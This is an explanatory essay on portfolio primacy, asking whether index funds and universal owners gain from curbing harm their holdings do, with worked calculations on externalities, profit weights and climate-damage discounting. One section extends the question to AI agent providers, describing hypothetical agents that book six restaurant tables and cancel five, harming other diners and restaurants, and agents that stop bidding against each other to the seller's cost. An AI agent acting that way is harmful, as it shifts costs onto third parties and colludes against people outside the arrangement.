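# Portfolio primacy: whether owners of the whole market, or providers of millions of AI agents, gain from curbing the harm their own holdings or agents do

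## The claim that owners of the whole market gain when firms do less harm

Portfolio primacy is the strategy of raising the value of a whole investment portfolio, even at the expense of some of the companies in it. When a company saves money by harming other companies, investors who own a slice of nearly every large company share in both the saving and the damage. If the damage is larger, they would be richer if the company stopped. Supporters conclude that the biggest investment funds have a selfish reason to press companies to pollute less, and might do so where governments have failed to act. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2023) examined whether this would work for climate change and expected very modest results.

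### Externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people or firms not involved in it. For example, a chemical plant might discharge untreated waste into a river, forcing a brewery and a bottling company downstream to buy filters for the water they draw. The plant's owners don't pay for the filters, so they have no financial reason to treat the waste, even if treatment would cost less than the filters.

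Governments usually respond to a case like this by taxing the waste or setting a legal limit on it. A merger would also work, because a single owner of all three businesses would pay for the filters and so would treat the waste whenever that was cheaper. Economists say that such an owner internalizes the cost of the waste. The case for portfolio primacy starts from the idea that somebody who holds shares in all three companies is partly in the same position.

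### Index funds and the reason to diversify

The cheapest way to hold shares in almost the whole market is an index fund, which follows a published list, such as the S&P 500's roughly 500 large American companies, instead of picking stocks. The manager buys every security on the list, or a representative sample, so that the fund's value tracks the index, according to the Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026). Fees tend to be low mainly because nobody has to research which company will do well. Fund companies first sold index funds in the 1970s. By the end of 2025, American index funds, including those that hold bonds, had $19.1 trillion in assets.

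Most large indexes weight each company by its market value. A fund that tracks such an index and is worth 5% of its total value therefore owns about 5% of each company in it, including both the polluter and the brewery.

People buy these funds in order to diversify, which means spreading money over many holdings so that no single failure does much damage. Harry Markowitz worked out the theory in 1952, and a simplified case shows how it operates. Suppose every share has the same volatility s (the standard deviation of its yearly return) and any two shares have the same correlation r, which is 0 if their returns are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. A portfolio split equally among n shares then has this variance:

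s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

With s at 40% and r at 0.25, a single share has a volatility of 40%, ten shares together about 23%, and a hundred about 20%. Another thousand shares would change almost nothing, because the term 1/n shrinks toward zero as the investor adds companies, but the part that depends on r stays.

Diversification removes idiosyncratic risk, the risk particular to one company, such as a failed drug trial or a factory fire, but not systematic risk, which affects the whole market, as a recession does. Gordon (2022) notes in *Systematic Stewardship* that investors compete to diversify, so the market generally pays them only for bearing the risk that remains. He proposes that diversified funds use their influence over companies mainly to lower systematic risk.

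Harm that one company does to others can therefore hurt a diversified investor in two ways. A steady cost, like the filter bill, lowers the portfolio's average return. A danger that would hit most companies at once, like severe climate change or a banking collapse, adds to the risk that diversification cannot remove. Many harms both lower the average return and add to this risk.

### One polluter, two ideas of the owner's interest

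Shareholder primacy is the view that a company should be run to raise the value of its own shares. Portfolio primacy also aims to make money for shareholders, but it counts all of their holdings. Tallarita defines portfolio primacy as a strategy to maximize portfolio value "even when doing so sacrifices the value of some individual companies".

Suppose the plant on the river saves $10 million a year by leaving its waste untreated, while the brewery and the bottler together spend $14 million a year on filters. An investor who owns shares only in the plant wants the discharge to continue, provided it is legal and does not drive customers away. Directors who follow shareholder primacy will agree. An index fund that owns 5% of each of the three companies gains $500,000 a year from the plant's saving but bears $700,000 of the filter bill, so the discharge costs it a net $200,000 a year. Under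 portfolio primacy, the fund should press the plant to treat its waste, even though its shares in the plant will then be worth less.

Selling those shares would not help, because the fund would still own the brewery and still pay for the filters. An index fund could hardly sell them anyway, since it has to hold the companies in its index. Its remaining tool is stewardship, which means using votes and talks with management to influence companies.

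The result depends heavily on who is downstream. Suppose the total harm is still $14 million, but only $6 million of it falls on the brewery and the bottler, and the other $8 million falls on townspeople whose wells go bad. Society still loses more than the plant saves. But the fund now bears $300,000 of the harm and collects $500,000 of the saving, so it makes money from the discharge and no longer has a financial reason to stop it.

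### From pension funds to index funds

A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its holdings resemble the whole economy. Gordon traces the term to the 1990s, when its advocates had pension funds in mind. Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American campaigners for shareholder rights, wrote in *Watching the Watchers* (1996) that a pension fund could care about pollution, vocational education and the retraining of workers. An owner confined to one company or industry would reject spending on these things because it would put the company at a disadvantage against its competitors. The same year, Robert Hansen and John Lott published an economic model in which diversified investors take into account the externalities between their companies and want managers to maximize the value of the portfolio.

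James Hawley and Andrew Williams extended the argument to politics in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), which sketched an agenda for universal owners to take a growing part in making public policy. Investor organizations later adopted the idea, including a United Nations-backed network that applied it to environmental damage in a 2011 report. In November 2017, as Tallarita recounts, the head of Japan's government pension fund, a very large investor, used the universal owner's reasoning, saying that the fund's returns came mainly from how the whole market did and much less from how particular companies did. The fund would therefore hire social and environmental experts, in the hope that a better-functioning society and economy would raise the market's return.

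Legal scholars took up the subject in earnest from 2020, starting with an article by Madison Condon on externalities and owners who hold the whole market. John Coffee followed in 2021, then Gordon, and Luca Enriques with Alessandro Romano, in 2022. Most of them had climate change in mind. Johannes Stroebel and Jeffrey Wurgler surveyed 861 finance academics, professionals, regulators and policy economists, and 48% put institutional investors among the three most important mechanisms for getting companies to cut their carbon footprint.

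Monks and Minow had written about pension funds, which invest for their own members' retirement. The newer articles deal largely with the three largest managers of index funds (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three), which invest other people's savings for a fee. The savers keep the gains and bear the losses, but the manager usually votes the shares.

### How much of the market these investors hold

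Institutions held less than 20% of American shares in the early 1970s and now hold about 67%, according to Brav, Lund and Zhao (2026) in *Flows, Financing Decisions, and Institutional Ownership of the U.S. Equity Market*. In 2024, asset managers held 65% of listed shares in the United States and 59% in the United Kingdom, according to *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Institutional investors own nearly half of all listed shares worldwide (OECD corporate governance factbook, 2025).

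Those totals overstate the number of universal owners. They take in hedge funds that bet on a handful of companies, along with stock pickers of every sort. A narrower measure is the share held by index funds that invest mainly in American companies, which the Investment Company Institute puts at 19% of the value of US stocks at the end of 2025, up from 11% ten years before. The institute is the fund industry's trade association and describes this as a small share. Counting other money that tracks an index, outside such funds, gives a larger number: the paper *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* cites an estimate that around a third of equity assets are passively managed. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance matters.)

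*Activist investors are losing the Big Three* (Goswami, 2025) reports that the Big Three together owned roughly 20% of the US stock market in December 2025. This is close to the index funds' 19% only by coincidence, because the three firms also run funds that pick stocks, and other companies sell index funds too. Brav and colleagues found that Vanguard held 8.28% of the market at the end of 2022, BlackRock 6.98% and State Street 3.84%. Vanguard had held 1.21% in 1999. Because their holdings are spread so evenly, the three rank among the top five shareholders in 90% of S&P 500 companies, according to Giné's *How institutional investors changed governance mechanisms around the world*.

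It is now less clear that the Big Three's share of votes will keep rising. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) calculated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* that the Big Three cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies and could cast as much as 40% within two decades. Brav and colleagues have since found that the flow of new money, relative to each manager's size, has slowed. Vanguard's has fallen steadily toward zero, BlackRock's has averaged only slightly above zero since 2009, and State Street's has been slightly negative over the past decade. A manager's share of votes can still rise without new money, because companies buy back their own shares and index funds generally do not sell into buybacks. But a forecast that extends the growth of the 2010s now looks too high.

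At current ownership levels, the Big Three's clients share in about twenty cents of each dollar that American listed companies gain or lose through their effects on one another.

### The same question about AI agents

A provider, meaning a company that builds AI agents and runs them for many users, can be in a similar position. An AI agent is a program, built on a model like those behind chatbots, that acts for a user by booking, buying, bargaining and sending messages. If a provider has millions of users, some of the people an agent harms will be customers of the same provider.

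A user might ask an agent to find a good table for Saturday night. The agent reserves one at each of six restaurants, lets the user choose at the last minute, and cancels the other five. This suits the user, but other diners are turned away and the restaurants are left with empty tables. If the provider serves half the town, perhaps half of those diners are its own customers, turned away because of an agent it runs. Would the provider do better if none of its agents did this?

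A provider has a less direct stake in the harm than a fund does, but more direct control over it. A fund shares in the brewery's losses automatically because it owns part of the brewery. A provider collects a fee from its users, so a spoiled Saturday hurts it only if the user complains, pays less or leaves. However, a fund has to persuade the managers of the chemical plant, whereas a provider can change how its own agents behave.

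Four tests apply to both.

1. Does the owner or provider gain from the restraint, once it has counted what the restraint costs? For the fund, that cost includes the plant's lost profit. For the provider, it includes users who switch to a competitor whose agents will still book six tables.

2. How large is the captured share, the part of the total harm that falls on the owner's own holdings or the provider's own users? The townspeople with bad wells are outside the fund's accounts, and the restaurants may be outside the provider's.

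3. Who decides? The savers in a fund differ in what else they own and in what they care about, and so do the users of an agent. Gordon, who favors a version of the strategy, still warns that the people behind a fund may have interests apart from their portfolios. A user who asked for the best table may likewise object to an agent that holds back for the sake of strangers.

4. Is the restraint lawful, and is it fair to people outside the arrangement? An investor who owns both Home Depot and Lowe's, to borrow a case from *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*, has no wish to see the two home-improvement chains compete if competition shrinks their combined profits. That investor is curbing a "harm" between two holdings in just the sense that applied to the river, and shoppers pay for it in higher prices. Agents that stopped bidding against one another for the same secondhand car would save their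 users money at the seller's expense.

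## Calculating whether a diversified owner gains from curbing a harm

In the river example, the fund gained from stopping the discharge only when enough of the harm fell on its other holdings. A general version of that calculation also covers owners whose stakes differ from company to company.

### The gain condition

Suppose a cement maker could spend C on filters to catch the dust from its kilns. Other companies in the owner's portfolio would save B, because a nearby car plant would respray fewer doors and a solar farm would wash its panels less often. Everyone else, mostly people who breathe the dust, would gain D. All three amounts include future years, counted at their value today.

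An owner with a share s of the cement maker loses s × C. If it also holds a share t of each of the other companies, it gains t × B. The owner comes out ahead if:

t × B > s × C

Society as a whole comes out ahead if:

B + D > C

The owner ignores D because no company in its portfolio collects it. The stakes s and t affect only the owner's condition, since a dollar is worth the same to society whoever receives it. The same filters can therefore meet one condition and fail the other, as the table shows for filters that cost $100 million.

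| Stake in cement maker | Stake in other companies | B ($m) | D ($m) | Owner's net gain ($m) | Society's net gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 130 | 200 | 6.5 − 5 = +1.5 | +230 |
| 10% | 5% | 130 | 200 | 6.5 − 10 = −3.5 | +230 |
| 5% | 5% | 80 | 200 | 4 − 5 = −1 | +180 |
| 2% | 5% | 80 | 0 | 4 − 2 = +2 | −20 |

An owner with 5% of every company should press for the filters if the other companies save $130 million, but oppose them if those companies save only $80 million, even though society would then give up $180 million.

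When the two stakes are equal, they cancel, and the owner's condition becomes B > C. Somebody with a few thousand dollars in an index fund should therefore want the same thing as a fund that owns 5% of the market. Size affects only how much each gains or loses. The 5% owner nets $1.5 million from the filters, so a campaign that cost it $2 million would not be worth running. An owner with 0.01% of every company nets $3,000, which is too little to fund much of a campaign.

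Unequal stakes can lead an owner to want too little or too much done about the harm. If the filters save the other companies $130 million and an owner holds 5% of those companies, it stops wanting the filters once it holds more than 6.5% of the cement maker. A manager that runs stock-picking funds alongside its index funds could easily hold that much. An owner that holds little of the cement maker may instead demand filters that cost more than they are worth. An investor who has sold all its cement shares would favor filters at any price, but would have no votes at the cement maker to press for them.

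Portfolio primacy doesn't always leave the restrained company worse off. Suppose ten companies each harm the other nine, and each could stop at a cost of $100 million, sparing the rest $130 million in total. If only one company stops, it loses $100 million. If all ten stop, each pays $100 million and saves $130 million on average, for an average net gain of $30 million. Even an investor who owned just one typical company would welcome that outcome, but couldn't bring it about through that company alone, whereas an owner with votes at all ten might.

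### Cutting a harm by degrees

The filters are all or nothing, but a company can usually cut a harm a little at a time, starting with the cheapest measures. An owner with equal stakes in all its portfolio companies would want the cuts to continue until preventing the next ton costs as much as the damage that ton does to those companies. Society would want them to continue until that cost equals the damage to everybody.

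Suppose each ton does the same damage, 40% of it to companies in the portfolio, and the cost of preventing another ton rises in a straight line from zero. The owner then gains most from making 40% of the cut that would be best for society. Because these tons are the cheapest to prevent, the smaller cut still delivers 64% (1 − 0.6²) of the net benefit to society of the best cut. An owner that bears less than half the harm can therefore do a lot of good, though it may do none if the only remedy is a single expensive project.

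### Models of companies with the same owners

Economists had worked out the extreme case well before index funds became large. In Rotemberg's *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance* (1984) and the models that followed it, companies serve shareholders who all hold the whole market, so they behave like divisions of a single firm and maximize their joint profit. The simplest form of the result assumes that there is no uncertainty and that shareholders neither buy from the companies nor work for them. A single firm would fit the filters whenever B exceeded C. It would also have no reason to let its divisions undercut one another on price.

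The model in Roger Gordon's *Do Publicly Traded Corporations Act in the Public Interest?* (1990), which is unrelated to Jeffrey Gordon's systematic stewardship, allows for risk and taxes. Each investor divides money between safe bonds and a slice of the entire stock market, and managers follow the wishes of the median shareholder. In the standard account, a company invests until another dollar of capital would add no more to its own profit, after tax and allowing for risk, than the dollar would earn in bonds. In Gordon's model, managers instead add up the effect on profits at every company, including any damage to the others. They also count some of the tax their company pays as a benefit, because part of it comes back to shareholders through public spending.

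The companies in this model take full account of the harm they do to one another, however unequal wealth is. A rich investor owns more of each company than a poor one but holds them in the same proportions, so the two agree about trade-offs between companies. They may disagree about everything else. For example, if a plant's smoke reaches only the few shareholders who live nearby, the median shareholder, who lives elsewhere, lets it continue. Roger Gordon thought shareholders were more likely to support cuts in pollution that spreads widely, such as fluorocarbons.

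The model also implies that a company whose few owners each have much of their wealth in it would ignore its effect on other companies. Public companies, by contrast, have a reason to curb harm to one another, but also a reason to charge monopoly prices. Which matters more depends on the industry.

Hansen and Lott's argument in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* (1996) applies to any effect of one company's actions on the value of another. The companies can be competitors, or a supplier and its customer. The effect can be physical, like dust, or work entirely through prices, as when a new supermarket takes trade from an old one.

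Takeovers provide a test, because when a bidder pays $1 billion too much for a company, that money goes to the target's shareholders. An investor who owns 5% of both companies loses $50 million on the bidder and gains $50 million on the target, so they have no reason to object. Hansen and Lott examined how merger offers varied with this cross-ownership.

### Shareholders also buy things

As the title of Hansen and Lott's article indicates, shareholders are consumers too. Part of D may reach the owner personally, through cleaner air or lower prices. If d stands for the owner's own part of D, the condition becomes:

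t × B + d > s × C

For the investors who hold most of the stock market's value, d is probably too small to matter. Suppose a price rise moves $100 million from customers to companies, and customers lose another $20 million in value because some of them stop buying. An investor who owns a millionth of every company gains $100. If they shop like the average person in a country of 300 million, they lose 40 cents as a customer. Someone who owns an average person's share of the companies gains 33 cents and loses 40, so they would prefer the lower price. But a small number of people hold most of the shares, and therefore most of the votes.

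More recent work gives consumers a larger role. Ericson (2026), in *What Do Shareholders Want?*, argues that shareholders want companies to put some weight on consumers' welfare, out of both self-interest and altruism. Companies are unusually well placed to help consumers because they can lower inefficiently high prices.

A small cut from the most profitable price loses the seller much less than it gains buyers. If a film costs nothing to stream, sells 100 viewings at $10, and gains ten more for each dollar off the price, then the most it can earn is $1,000, at $10. At $9 it sells 110 viewings and earns $990, so the seller gives up $10 and viewers are about $105 better off. Shareholders who cared about viewers even a tenth as much as about profit would accept that trade.

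In a survey experiment with a representative sample, Ericson found that only 7% would vote to have a company purely maximize profit. Respondents give up nothing when they vote in a survey, so this is weak evidence of what people would sacrifice. It does suggest that people who invest through a fund care about more than the value of their portfolio.

### From owners' interests to companies' decisions

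The gain condition describes what one owner wants. To predict what a company will do, economists have to combine owners who want different things, and they usually do it with profit weights. A profit weight is how much a firm's managers count a dollar of another firm's profit, relative to a dollar of their own, because owners overlap. The company maximizes:

own profit + w₁ × profit of company 1 + w₂ × profit of company 2 + …

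The idea comes from a 2000 article by Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020) derive the weights from assumptions about investors and managers. Investors care about the value of their portfolios, and managers maximize an average of what their investors want, giving some investors more influence than others. A common further assumption is proportional control, which means that influence matches the size of the stake. If investor i owns sᵢ of the company and tᵢ of another, the weight on the other company's profit is then:

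w = (sum of sᵢ × tᵢ) ÷ (sum of sᵢ²)

A weight of 0 means the company ignores the other company's profit, and a weight of 1 means it treats that profit as its own, as it would after a merger. With a single influential owner, the weight w is t/s. The cement maker fits the filters if w × B exceeds C, which is the same as the gain condition.

Suppose the cement maker also has a founder who owns 20% of it and nothing else, alongside an index fund with 5% of every company. Thousands of small investors own the rest, and their squared stakes are too small to matter. The weight is 0.0025 ÷ 0.0425, or about 0.06, so the cement maker treats the $130 million saving as worth less than $8 million and does not fit the filters.

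If the founder sells out to small investors, the weight jumps to 1, and the cement maker values the other firms' profits as much as its own because of a fund that owns 5% of it. The formula is just as sensitive in the other direction. A new investor with only 2.7% of the cement maker and no other shares would be enough to stop it from installing the filters. If the Big Three replaced the single fund, with their average stakes at the end of 2022, the new investor would need 6.3%.

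These jumps are a reason to doubt that the formula describes real companies well. It implies that the average weight between pairs of S&P 500 companies rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. It can also produce weights above 1. If the only influential owner has 5% of the cement maker and 8% of the car plant, the weight is 1.6, and the cement maker should be willing to lose a dollar so that the car plant gains 63 cents.

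Economists use the term "tunneling" for shifting value out of one company to benefit an owner's other holdings. According to *Common Ownership in America*, the theory, taken literally, suggests that more than 10% of S&P 500 companies were tunneling by 2017. The paper calls such predictions "unrealistically strong" and sees them as a sign of a gap in economists' understanding of how companies are governed.

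The assumption that managers act on their owners' overlapping interests is the doubtful step. The formula is calculated from shareholdings and doesn't explain how a cement executive would learn what the funds want, or why that executive would accept lower profits to benefit a car plant. It is a useful measure of owners' incentive, but it doesn't show whether managers respond to that incentive.

The assumption is easier to believe where owners are few and closely involved. Irizawa (2026), in *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access*, applies profit weights to lithium, which companies refine from mined ore or extract from underground brine. Many of the mines and refineries share owners. A refiner with a stake in a mine gets back part of the mine's profit on the ore it buys, so the ore is in effect cheaper and the refiner produces more. But the mine has a reason to sell less ore to its part-owner's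 competitors. A brine producer also has a reason to limit its output if producing more would lower the price its owners get elsewhere.

Irizawa used the model to simulate transferring Chinese stakes in overseas producers to local owners. Purchases of ore on the open market rose by 21%, but total lithium output rose by only 0.06%, because extra output from brine almost made up for lower output from ore. Shared ownership had been raising some production and lowering other production by nearly equal amounts. Irizawa assumed proportional control rather than testing it.

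A higher weight need not lower output, even among competitors. *Characteristics Design* (Miyashita, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which companies choose what their products are like and how much to make. In the model, companies with common owners make their products less alike, and in a simplified symmetric case this leads them to produce more.

### Oil producers and the rest of the portfolio

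Condon (2019) extended this reasoning from single industries to the whole market in *Externalities and the Common Owner*. Condon argued that it could explain why institutional investors had begun jointly pressing fossil fuel companies over climate change, which looks odd if each investor wants the highest possible profit from its oil shares.

An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from Condon, shows what the argument requires. Suppose a large asset manager's clients own 7% of every listed company, including a group of oil producers worth $600 billion. The manager persuades the producers to adopt a plan that prevents 4 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions over its lifetime and lowers their value by 10%, or $60 billion. Each ton would have done $100 of damage, a figure that depends on a discount rate because much of the damage lies decades ahead. The plan avoids $400 billion of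 harm. If 20% of that would have fallen on companies in the portfolio, B is $80 billion.

The clients lose 7% of $60 billion, which is $4.2 billion, and gain 7% of $80 billion, which is $5.6 billion, so the plan leaves them $1.4 billion better off. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the starting figures | Loss on oil shares ($bn) | Gain on other shares ($bn) | Net ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
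| None | 4.2 | 5.6 | +1.4 |
| The producers lose 15% of their value | 6.3 | 5.6 | −0.7 |
| State-owned producers replace a third of the emissions | 4.2 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| The clients own 4% of the other companies | 4.2 | 3.2 | −1.0 |
| 10% of the harm falls on portfolio companies | 4.2 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Each ton does $200 of damage | 4.2 | 11.2 | +7.0 |

Society gains more than $200 billion in every row, leaving aside any rise in fuel prices. But four fairly modest changes turn the clients' gain into a loss, and some of them are quite likely. State-owned oil companies, whose shares the manager mostly cannot buy, could well pump more if listed producers pumped less. A manager whose clients hold mainly American shares will also own less of the foreign companies that the plan protects.

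If the producers cut emissions simply by selling less oil, its price rises and other oil companies in the portfolio earn more. This adds to the clients' gain, but the money comes from motorists and airlines, not from avoided climate damage. Counting those profits in B would make the owner look more public-spirited than it is.

The most uncertain figure is probably the captured share, which is the share of the climate damage that falls on companies in the portfolio. The example puts it at 20%. If the other figures keep their starting values, the manager's clients break even at 15%.

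## Estimating how much of the harm falls on the portfolio

In the oil example, the manager's clients gained only if companies in the portfolio would have borne at least 15% of the climate damage that the plan prevented. Companies don't publish what they lose to other companies' emissions, so investors have to estimate that share. They first need to put a price on the whole harm, including the part that falls on people who own no shares. Then they need to estimate how much of it will come out of the profits of companies they own, and what those lost profits are worth today.

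### The 2011 estimate for universal owners

*Universal Ownership* (2011), from the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), was an early attempt to estimate how much of the harm from all kinds of environmental damage falls on investors' portfolios. PRI and the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative hired Trucost, a firm that tracks companies' environmental impacts, to do the research.

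Trucost reviewed more than 1,000 studies to find what each ton of pollution, or each unit of water, fish or timber, costs society. It multiplied these prices by the quantities the world emitted or used in 2008. The total came to $6.6 trillion, or 11% of world output. Greenhouse gases accounted for $4.5 trillion of this, at $85 a ton, a price Trucost took from the Stern Review, a 2006 study for the British government.

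The 3,000 largest listed companies and their suppliers caused $2.15 trillion of the damage, about a third. For an investor with $10 billion in a world index, the proportional share of the companies' damage was $560 million a year, more than half of the investor's share of the companies' earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. PRI presented this as the proportion of earnings that "could be at risk".

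But the $560 million is harm that the companies cause, and much of it falls on other people. It would come out of the companies' earnings if governments made them pay for it, which is a different risk from being harmed by the pollution themselves. A fund that held only coal companies would look far worse on this measure than one that held only seaside hotels, although the hotels have more to lose from rising seas.

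PRI did describe how damage gets back to a diversified investor, through insurance premiums, taxes, dearer supplies and disasters. In 2000, for example, ozone near the ground destroyed crops worth $14 billion to $26 billion, and scarcer crops raise costs for food companies. Lacking data on the size of these effects, PRI relied on a theoretical argument. Over long periods, companies' cash flows are a roughly stable share of gross domestic product (GDP). If an owner holds a stake s in every company, and k is the companies' share of GDP, then:

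portfolio value = s × k × (value today of all future GDP)

A fall in GDP therefore lowers the portfolio's value by the same percentage. PRI concluded that if environmental damage cut GDP by 11%, or by the 18% that Trucost projected for 2050, a universal owner's cash flows would fall by nearly as much.

The formula is a reasonable first guess. But the $85 a ton covers two centuries of future damage, and part of it is harm to health and nature that isn't counted in GDP, so the 11% is not a fall in GDP.

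An equal percentage fall also doesn't mean that the portfolio bears much of the harm. The 3,000 companies were worth about $30 trillion. If they earned as much relative to their value as the companies in the index, they earned at most $3.4 trillion, which is less than 6% of that year's world output of $60 trillion. So if climate change reduced every income in the world by the same percentage, these companies would bear less than 6% of the loss, and their lenders and the tax authorities would absorb some of that. Workers, governments and other businesses would bear the rest. This calculation is rough, but 6% is well below the 15% that the oil plan needed.

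### Losses that miss large companies

PRI's formula spreads the damage evenly. Tallarita thinks large companies will suffer less than everybody else because they can adapt. A multinational, unlike a family farm, can move production to a cooler country or pay for better cooling in its factories. In Nigeria, small farmers grow about 90% of the rice, wheat and other food crops, and no stock index includes them.

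Some of this harm still reaches listed companies through their sales, because a farmer who loses a harvest buys less soap and phone credit. Deaths affect companies least, because when somebody dies a company loses only a customer or a worker, which is a tiny part of what that person and their family lose. Yet Tallarita cites a projection that, with high emissions, climate change will by the end of the century raise the world's death rate about as much as all cancers, or all infectious diseases, do now.

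Estimates based on GDP also miss most of this. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), which compares recent studies of temperature and GDP on a common basis, therefore counts the health effects of heat and wildfire smoke separately. Adding them raises the total harm and lowers the portfolio's share of it.

Tallarita points out that owners may also prefer different remedies than the public does. If a city could afford a sea wall around either its container port or the houses behind it, a portfolio that included the port's operator would do better if the city protected the port.

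### Where the companies do business

Climate change will probably do the most damage in poor countries, where index funds own little. Tallarita examined BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange), which together held $1.4 trillion. Companies based in India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America made up less than 3% of the funds' assets. Since a company based in Ohio may sell a lot in Brazil, Tallarita also traced where the companies' revenue came from.

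| Region | Share of funds' revenue | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | 66% | 51% | 14% |
| China | 12% | 17% | 18% |
| India | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| Africa and the Middle East | 3% | 7% | 26% |
| Latin America | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 14% | 16% | 15% |

India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together provide 8% of the revenue, against 15% of world GDP and 52% of the population. Tallarita combined these figures with the economist Richard Tol's estimate of how much another ton of carbon will harm each country. He found that the funds bear less than half of their "fair share", which is what they would bear if both their revenue and the damage were distributed across countries in proportion to GDP. This calculation assumes that companies bear all the local harm in proportion to their local sales, which favors the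 case for portfolio primacy because it ignores the first discount.

The size of this second discount depends heavily on which estimate of the damage is right. Tol puts 0.6% of the global cost in the United States and 30.4% in Africa. William Nordhaus, another economist who models climate damage, puts 15% in the United States and 3% in Africa. Tallarita acknowledges that a less unequal estimate would shrink the bias, though funds would still be weighted toward the safer countries. The estimate of "less than half" is therefore near the pessimistic end.

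### Damage that arrives late

A dollar that arrives in the future is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime. If the yearly rate of return is r, a benefit F that arrives in t years is worth this much now:

F ÷ (1 + r)^t

Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1% of the economy and is considering a measure that companies would pay for in 2023. The measure would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100, 77 years later. The fund's share of that benefit is $10 billion, and the table shows the most the fund would pay for it.

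| Yearly rate | (1 + r)^77 | Value in 2023 of $10 billion in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern Review) | 2.9 | $3.4 billion |
| 2% | 4.6 | $2.2 billion |
| 3% | 9.7 | $1.0 billion |
| 7% | 183 | $55 million |

In a survey that Tallarita cites, 92% of experts were comfortable with a discount rate somewhere between 1% and 3% for society's decisions. But investors in shares have historically earned about 7% a year after inflation, and Tallarita thinks they discount climate benefits at close to that rate. The fund would then pay only 2.5% of what it would pay at a 2% rate. Because it bears 1% of the measure's cost, it would support the measure if the total cost to companies were at most $5.5 billion, compared with about $218 billion at a 2% rate.

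For damage this distant, the third discount is far larger than the other two and the hardest to estimate. Tallarita concedes that the market might discount climate benefits at a rate as low as society's. The 7% return on shares is partly a reward for risk, since shares tend to do badly when the economy does. If severe climate change would reduce the value of the whole portfolio, preventing it works somewhat like insurance, and people accept low returns on insurance. But the worst damage could instead follow decades of fast growth, when there is more to damage and investors are richer. A high rate would then make more sense.

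### Savers who own few shares

The estimates so far measure the harm to a portfolio, which can differ from the harm to the people whose savings are in it. As Gordon notes, the wealthiest households own most shares, so a portfolio's value reflects little of the costs that fall on everyone else. Much of the economy is also privately held, and Gordon cites research finding that listed companies contributed less to American employment and GDP in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

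Suppose a nurse has $20,000 in an index fund and owns a $300,000 house near a river. A 5% fall in the fund costs the nurse $1,000, but a 5% fall in the price of the house costs $15,000. The nurse should be willing to give up some of the fund's value to reduce flooding, but a manager who looked only at the portfolio would miss this. Another saver in the same fund might work at an oil refinery and lose more from the plan to reduce flooding than from the floods. Gordon's warning that people have interests apart from their portfolios therefore applies both to savers who would gain from curbing the harm and to those who would lose.

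### Newer and larger estimates of damage

Advocates of system-level investing, which aims to protect the economy that a portfolio depends on, reply that the old damage estimates were far too low. Earlier studies implied that a permanent rise of 1°C would lower world output by 1% to 3%. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, found a long-run fall of more than 20%. They used global temperature, which is more closely related to extreme weather than the national temperatures used in most earlier research. They put the social cost of carbon, meaning the total damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, above $1,200, compared with the $85 Trucost had used.

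They also expect much of the damage to come early. If the world is 3°C warmer than before industrialization by 2100, their model has output 28% lower in 2050 and 53% lower in 2100 than it would be without further warming, according to Altiorem's *The macroeconomic impact of climate change*, a summary of the paper. Earlier damage weakens the third discount, because a benefit 25 years away is worth 30% as much at a 7% rate as at a 2% rate, while one 77 years away is worth 2.5% as much.

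Warming may hurt rich countries too. Wharton's *Sounding the Alarm on a Looming Climate Financial Crisis* (2025) includes a severe scenario, with 3.2°C of warming, in which GDP falls by 10% to 12% in the United States, Canada and much of Europe and by nearly 24% in China. Funds that hold mostly American and European companies would still have an advantage, but a much smaller one than Tol's figures suggest.

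Large estimates like these may be too high. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* warns that it is unclear how well such studies account for people adapting to a change they expect. If people adapt well, estimates based on past responses to sudden heat will exaggerate the eventual loss.

Other researchers estimate the loss in share prices directly. This largely avoids the problem of the three discounts, because a model of an index's future dividends covers only the companies in the index and uses an investor's discount rate. Waidelich, Klaassen and Steffen (2025), in *The risks of climate tipping points for financial investors*, studied two broad indexes, one of developed markets and one of emerging markets. In a moderate-emissions scenario, they expect climate damage to lower the indexes' value by 1% to 15%, depending on the index and on how they model the damage.

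Rebonato, Kainth and Melin estimated much larger losses in *How Does Climate Risk Affect Global Equity Valuations?* (2024). They found more than 40% of the value of the world's shares at risk unless emissions fall faster, and more than 50% if the climate is close to tipping points, beyond which changes such as the melting of ice sheets become hard to reverse. Prompt emissions cuts would keep the loss below 10%, according to Funds Europe's *Climate-related global equity losses could "exceed 50%", say academics* (2024). These estimates may differ from those of Waidelich and colleagues partly because Rebonato and colleagues let the discount rate vary with the state of the economy.

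Cushing (2025), in *The Long Term Will Be Decided Now*, uses the 40% figure to argue that pension funds should press for lower emissions. Cushing, who runs the sustainable finance campaign at the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, gives the example of a young teacher who may not retire for 30 years. He compares the $2.3 trillion that fossil fuel assets could lose by 2040, if countries meet their climate pledges, with the much larger cost of unchecked warming. But that larger cost is spread across the whole world, and the teacher's pension fund would not bear most of it. The 40% loss on shares is better evidence for Cushing's case because it measures what investors themselves stand to lose.

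### Whether larger damage is enough

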